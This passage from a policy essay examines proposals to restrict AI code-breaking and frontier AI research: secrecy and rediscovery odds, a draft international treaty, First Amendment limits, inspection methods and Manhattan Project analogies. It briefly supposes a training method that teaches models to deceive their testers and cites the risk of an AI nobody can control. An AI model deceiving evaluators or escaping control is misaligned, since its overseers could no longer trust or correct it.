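The best argument for restriction is that the public cannot replace its encryption quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography, and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Many hospitals and local governments will presumably take longer. If someone publishes or steals an attack before old systems are replaced, their owners will be exposed and able to do little about it. Officials fear that China could steal the companies' work, according to VandeHei, and Linwei Ding's thefts from Google make the fear reasonable.

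Cryptographic secrets have sometimes lasted for years. By 1974, researchers at IBM, a private company, knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and designed an American encryption standard to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM and its researchers kept the method secret for about sixteen years, until Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who had discovered it independently, published it in 1990.

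Other secrets don't last as long. In 1973, Clifford Cocks at GCHQ, the British code-breaking agency, found a form of encryption that lets people publish one key and keep another private. GCHQ did not reveal this until 1997, but Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology discovered the same method in 1977, and it became known by their initials, RSA. GCHQ had a small, vetted, state-employed workforce and no leak seems to have occurred, yet its lead over outsiders lasted less than four years.

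*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) makes a similar argument about the AI companies. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography, and she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She supports careful disclosure of attacks on systems in use, since people need time to fix them, but distinguishes this from slowing the research itself. She argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security researcher, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

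The earlier formula for leaks, with *n* people who each have a chance *p* of leaking in a year, can be extended to include rediscovery. If *m* outside groups each have an independent chance *r* of finding the secret themselves, it survives the year with probability

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>(1 − *r*)<sup>*m*</sup>.

Clearances and small teams improve only the first part. If *p* is 0.1% and five foreign laboratories each have a 30% chance (*r*) of finding the weakness, cutting the team from 1,000 people to 100 raises the overall chance of keeping the secret from 6% to only 15%. These numbers are invented, and the real value of *r* is the main point in dispute. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that *r* is not small for a company with a similar model, though they did not say whether they had found the same ones. The government's announcement of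 2 December may have raised *r* by confirming to every other laboratory that a weakness existed, but the government could hardly have urged people to replace their encryption without giving some reason.

Delay also does less for secrets that must last a long time. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, expressed the problem as a simple inequality. If a message must stay secret for *x* years, replacing the encryption takes *y* years and an attacker can break the old encryption after *z* years, some messages will be exposed when

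*x* + *y* > *z*.

A password that changes every month has a small *x*, so delaying the attack until the replacement is finished protects it, but a six-month delay does almost nothing to protect a medical record that must stay private for 20 years.

A pause on research could also leave the replacements less well tested. Cryptographers learn to trust a method by trying to break it and failing, and Schneier was surprised by the NSA's advice because the post-quantum methods are all relatively new. On 30 November, Anthropic had published AI-discovered results on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of these replacements. One result was a new quantum attack, though Goldwasser thinks it would need astronomical resources to threaten systems now in use. If American companies stop this work, they may discover a serious flaw only after everyone has switched to the replacements.

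The proposed first look has a further drawback, because the NSA both protects encryption and breaks it. If it learns of a weakness before anyone else, it can warn the people who depend on the encryption or use the weakness to read foreign messages. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) gives a reason to distrust the agency. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 exposed the NSA's secret efforts to weaken cryptography, including its influence on a federal standard for generating keys, which the standards agency later withdrew. Castro also recalls the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption device to which the government would have held spare keys. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist, was able to find a serious flaw in the chip because he did not need the NSA's permission to study it, and the government eventually dropped the plan.

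These objections apply more strongly to a permanent clearance system than to a short delay in publishing a particular attack. Goldwasser accepts such delays, and the companies have already agreed to withhold their methods. Unlike a clearance requirement, a delay has a natural end, when most systems have moved to the new encryption. The longer a clearance requirement lasts, the more likely it is that a laboratory it doesn't cover will find the same weakness.

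## Proposals to restrict AI research by law

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, contains a draft treaty that would restrict research on AI itself, whereas the NSA's proposals concern one use of AI, code-breaking. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and cite the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent. They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, could lead to human extinction. They accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

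### Why the treaty covers ideas as well as chips

Much of the treaty concerns computing power. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and required approval for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

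Better methods would gradually defeat these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After *t* years, *n* chips could therefore do what takes

*n* × 3<sup>*t*</sup>

chips today. Sixteen chips would be worth 48 after one year and nearly 3,900 after five. A single invention can also save years at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. If this went on, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which the drafters consider wrong even if it is possible.

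Article VIII therefore restricts four kinds of research: methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of training models outside monitored facilities, advances in manufacturing AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal.

An international body would have a Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, that would classify restricted research as "controlled" or "prohibited". Governments would monitor controlled research and let the division review it. Governments would have to stop prohibited research by anyone on their territory, and could not help it elsewhere by funding, teaching or publishing it. These rules would cover a company in one country that hires an engineer in a second to operate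 chips in a third. The division could change the definitions as the technology changed.

### How far Restricted Data is a precedent

The drafters quote the 1946 definition of Restricted Data as an example of a government restricting a whole subject in advance. They acknowledge that nobody has settled whether the rule is constitutional when it covers private work. They conclude that because private researchers can produce restricted information by accident, someone has to decide every day where the boundary lies. The Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency does this for nuclear information, and the Research Controls division would do it for AI. Each country would also give researchers a secure way to report restricted discoveries they had made by accident.

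The Atomic Energy Act is a weaker precedent than it looks, because it was never meant to stop weapons research. It limits access to the results to authorised people, while the government's own laboratories continue to produce more. It does not punish private citizens merely for working out a secret. Article VIII would make the research itself illegal, for governments as well as companies. In 1939, even Leo Szilard asked physicists only to stop publishing, not to stop experimenting.

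Officials would also find it harder to decide which research the law covers. They can usually tell whether a document is about one of the three subjects of Restricted Data, but they would have to predict whether a new training method would "materially advance" superintelligence, and researchers themselves are often wrong about where their work will lead.

Article IX leaves penalties to each country but requires them to be strong enough to deter. The drafters suggest that governments might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They also want to pay people to comply, and cite the Moscow centre that gave former Soviet weapons scientists civilian work.

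### What an American court would ask

In the United States, such a ban would have to comply with the First Amendment, because a treaty cannot override the Constitution. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) analyses a domestic version in which government agencies could classify AI research, including private research, and punish people who published it.

Courts would probably treat a government ban on publishing an AI method as a classic prior restraint, because it would forbid particular speech in advance. The issue would arise only when officials tried to enforce a secrecy label, for example by asking a judge to stop a researcher from publishing. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. To get one, the government would have to prove that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", a test from the Pentagon Papers case.

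Suppose a researcher wants to publish a method that halves the cost of training a model. The extinction it might contribute to would be irreparable, but the damage would be neither direct nor immediate, because the method hurts nobody until someone uses it to train a dangerous model, which requires many chips and probably months of work. The damage is also far from certain. Mark and Scher point out that the government had direct evidence of what a nuclear bomb could do, and they know of no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even an existential one. Judge Warren's *Progressive* ruling did allow a terrible harm to make up for a low probability, but it does not bind other courts. The government would have a better case against someone about to publish a working attack on encryption that banks still use.

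Mark and Scher think model weights have less First Amendment protection than algorithms. People write training algorithms in readable code, argue about them and teach them in graduate courses. Nobody reads the weights, which are instructions to a machine. The appeals court in *Bernstein* similarly protected source code but not object code, the version that only a computer reads. Research inside a company may also get less protection than academic research.

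The Constitution probably gives the most protection to publishing research methods, which is what Article VIII most needs to restrict. The government could more easily stop a company from releasing a model's weights, but a published method might let other people train a similar model. A ban on running experiments might be easier to defend than a ban on describing them, because running an experiment is not obviously speech.

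Mark and Scher think licensing is the easier legal route. A company would have to show that a model was safe before training or releasing it, much as a drug company has to test a medicine. If a court decided that the model was speech, the licence would still be a prior restraint, but courts allow administrative prior restraints as long as the law sets clear standards, officials decide promptly, the applicant can go to court, and the government justifies any refusal.

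The government might not have to prove that disaster was close to restrict AI research. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let it forbid an American group to teach peaceful conflict resolution to two designated terrorist organisations. The government did not have to show that either organisation was about to attack the United States. Congress would still need to pass a new law to restrict AI research. Requiring licences for models would leave researchers free to publish their methods.

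### Auditors, reviewers and locked rooms

In June 2026, Aaron Scher, who helped write both the treaty and the legal analysis, published a list of 28 ways to verify a research ban. Several resemble nuclear practice.

One proposal is to place full-time auditors inside organisations that could easily resume banned research. OpenAI, for instance, could go on selling its existing models, but auditors would check that it was not developing better ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI auditor's job would be harder than a reactor inspector's, because recognising a new idea in a large body of code is harder than checking pumps and valves. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would provide the auditors, so a Chinese official might work inside an American company whose secrets China is accused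 of trying to steal. The treaty's drafters list leaks of sensitive information among its risks.

Scher also suggests reviewing controlled research before publication, perhaps with automated classifiers to save time. His precedents are the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which authorizes secrecy orders on patents. Some computer scientists post their code as they write it, so they would have to change their habits long before they had a paper to submit. Compulsory review would raise the problem of prior restraint in the United States, and reviewers would see only what researchers chose to send them.

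Interviews could reach people who submit nothing. Inspectors would question researchers who used to do restricted work or who now do similar work, and an official from the researcher's country could attend to prevent abuse. Chemical weapons inspectors have a right to interview staff, and international nuclear inspectors may interview plant operators. But a researcher who has broken the law has a strong reason to lie. Scher proposes research into better lie detectors, while noting that scientists have not shown today's polygraphs to be reliable for screening.

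The most intrusive of these measures might require researchers whose skills made them a risk to work in a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, the kind of secure room where American officials handle highly classified intelligence. The researchers could not bring in personal devices, and software would record what they did on their computers. Governments built such rooms to protect secrets, but this measure would use them to stop researchers from doing forbidden work unobserved.

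Scher puts more faith in intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find secret projects. The treaty would protect whistleblowers by voiding any non-disclosure agreement that stopped them from reporting banned research, and by offering asylum to them and their families. By contrast, the Army recruited workers at Oak Ridge to report colleagues who talked about the project.

A ban is easier to enforce against a large project because a secret is harder to keep among many people. Suppose, for illustration, that each person on a secret project has an independent 5% chance of reporting it in a given year. Someone would almost certainly report a project of 100 people within the year, but a project of ten would have a 60% chance of going unreported. The treaty's drafters accept that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might go unnoticed.

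### Eight chips

A few researchers could still achieve a lot, since about half the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing power than eight H100 chips. Scher calls clusters of that size effectively undetectable and knows of no method that could reliably find them all. The same threshold in total computation is about 10<sup>21</sup> operations, which eight H100s running at 40% of their top speed would finish in under four days.

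The treaty's chip rules would not catch them either. Eight H100s are half of what anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, and 10<sup>21</sup> operations are a tenth of the level at which a training run needs approval. A prohibited experiment could therefore look the same from outside as a permitted one.

Inspectors would have a better chance of catching banned research when somebody tried to use the result. Even a good idea is of limited value without enough chips to test it at full scale and train a large model. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored chips and look for methods that nobody knew before the ban. A secret team could still make a discovery, but it would need a hidden data centre to exploit it. Nuclear controls are similar: knowledge of bomb design has spread, but inspectors can still guard the uranium and plutonium. But a better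 training method reduces the number of chips a hidden project needs, whereas a better bomb design does not make plutonium much easier to produce.

The law might also deter people who were unlikely to be caught. Scher informally guesses that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress were proportional to effort, a threefold improvement that now takes one year would take 10 to 100 years. He calls the guess speculative, and progress may not fall that far, because those who continued could include some of the most determined people and a government with a secret programme.

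Fear of prison would not deter an AI model. In 2025, the treaty's drafters thought existing models were probably too weak to advance the research much by themselves, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Now that models do more of the research, inspectors would also have to check what people were using permitted models for. A secret project might need only chips and a copy of a capable model, and informants would be little help because it would have hardly any staff.

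### The argument over the Manhattan Project

American officials were comparing AI to the bomb before anyone drafted this treaty. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She finds the comparison useful in one respect, because it draws attention to how much power a single person can hold. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But the harm from a model comes later, when other people misuse it. AI companies also sell the public access to their models, which governments have never done with nuclear weapons,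 so laws designed to confine a dangerous technology are a poor fit for them.

Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, observes that the main developers, investment and intellectual property in AI are private, and thinks it is too late for governments to monopolise the technology. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* questions the White House's use of the Manhattan Project comparison, because the project took place during a war, when presidents can take extraordinary measures, and the United States is not at war with China. *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026) repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Unlike the Army, a government that banned frontier AI research would face investors with a great deal to lose.

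AI also has many more uses than the bomb. According to a commentary published by Lawfare, the idea that advanced AI is a "wonder weapon" is a bad inheritance from the Manhattan Project, and AI will probably be more like a general-purpose technology. If that is right, researchers working under Article VIII's exception for particular applications would have a constant incentive to work on general methods, because a better general method is often the easiest way to improve all the applications.

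Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She accepts most of the differences between nuclear weapons and AI but argues that the comparison is still useful, because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI and because the radical proposals of the 1940s make equally radical ones easier to discuss now. Her argument is a good reason to study Restricted Data but gives little reason to apply the same rules to AI. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI domestically is more urgent than building international frameworks.

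### Secrecy and safety research

Some of the works Hatz reviewed suggest that secrecy could make AI more dangerous. The philosopher Toby Ord considers a plan in which a leading AI project keeps its methods secret and leaves most of its safety research until just before it builds a very powerful system. He argues that the key ideas would leak even under security as tight as Los Alamos's, so rivals would be close behind and the leader would have very little time for safety research. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's own deliberations and the trust that rivals need to cooperate.

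The uranium storerooms at Oak Ridge were dangerous because secrecy separated the people who understood the hazard from the people creating it. The same could happen between AI companies. One company might discover that a training method teaches models to deceive their testers. It could not fully explain the danger without describing the method, and competitors using similar methods would need the warning most. Hatz also cites a study of American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with Russia and China, which found that more complex technology required more trust between the two sides, because each risked exposing sensitive information.

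These objections apply more to classification than to an outright ban. If nobody anywhere is allowed to develop a method, there are fewer hidden dangers to warn people about. If a government classified the research but let favoured companies continue, the danger would remain, and many of the outsiders who might notice it would no longer have access to the research.

### A state-led project

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a "US National Project", almost the opposite policy, in which the US would race to build advanced AI under government control. They consider it likely but far too dangerous, because the rush could lead to war, an authoritarian takeover or an AI that nobody can control. The government could nationalise the AI companies, start its own project or form a partnership with private firms. It might use the Defense Production Act, a law that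 lets it direct private industry for national defence, or attract companies with money, chips and help with security.

Barnett and Scher leave the terms of employment mostly open, but the choice between nationalisation and partnership would matter a great deal to researchers. Nationalisation would probably make them federal employees. In a partnership, they could keep their private employer, as DuPont's workers did at Hanford, while the government wrote clearance and secrecy requirements into the contract. Either way, the government would not need a born-secret law for research it was paying for and could largely avoid the First Amendment problem, because American courts have long enforced secrecy agreements that people sign to get government work.

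According to a comment on *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner believes that methods for training AI more cheaply will become vital national secrets, and that the researchers who know them will have to join a secret state project. If only citizens could get security clearances, the project would exclude the foreign nationals among these researchers, who could take their knowledge to an employer abroad.

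Losing a clearance would end an AI researcher's career, as it could a weapons scientist's in 1954, only if the researcher had nowhere else to work. The government would first have to close or absorb the private AI laboratories, and Barnett and Scher list how it might do so among their unanswered questions. They do see one advantage in a centralised project. If its leaders decided that the work had become too dangerous, they would have fewer separate developers to persuade, and the government could stop its own employees' research without passing a law against it.
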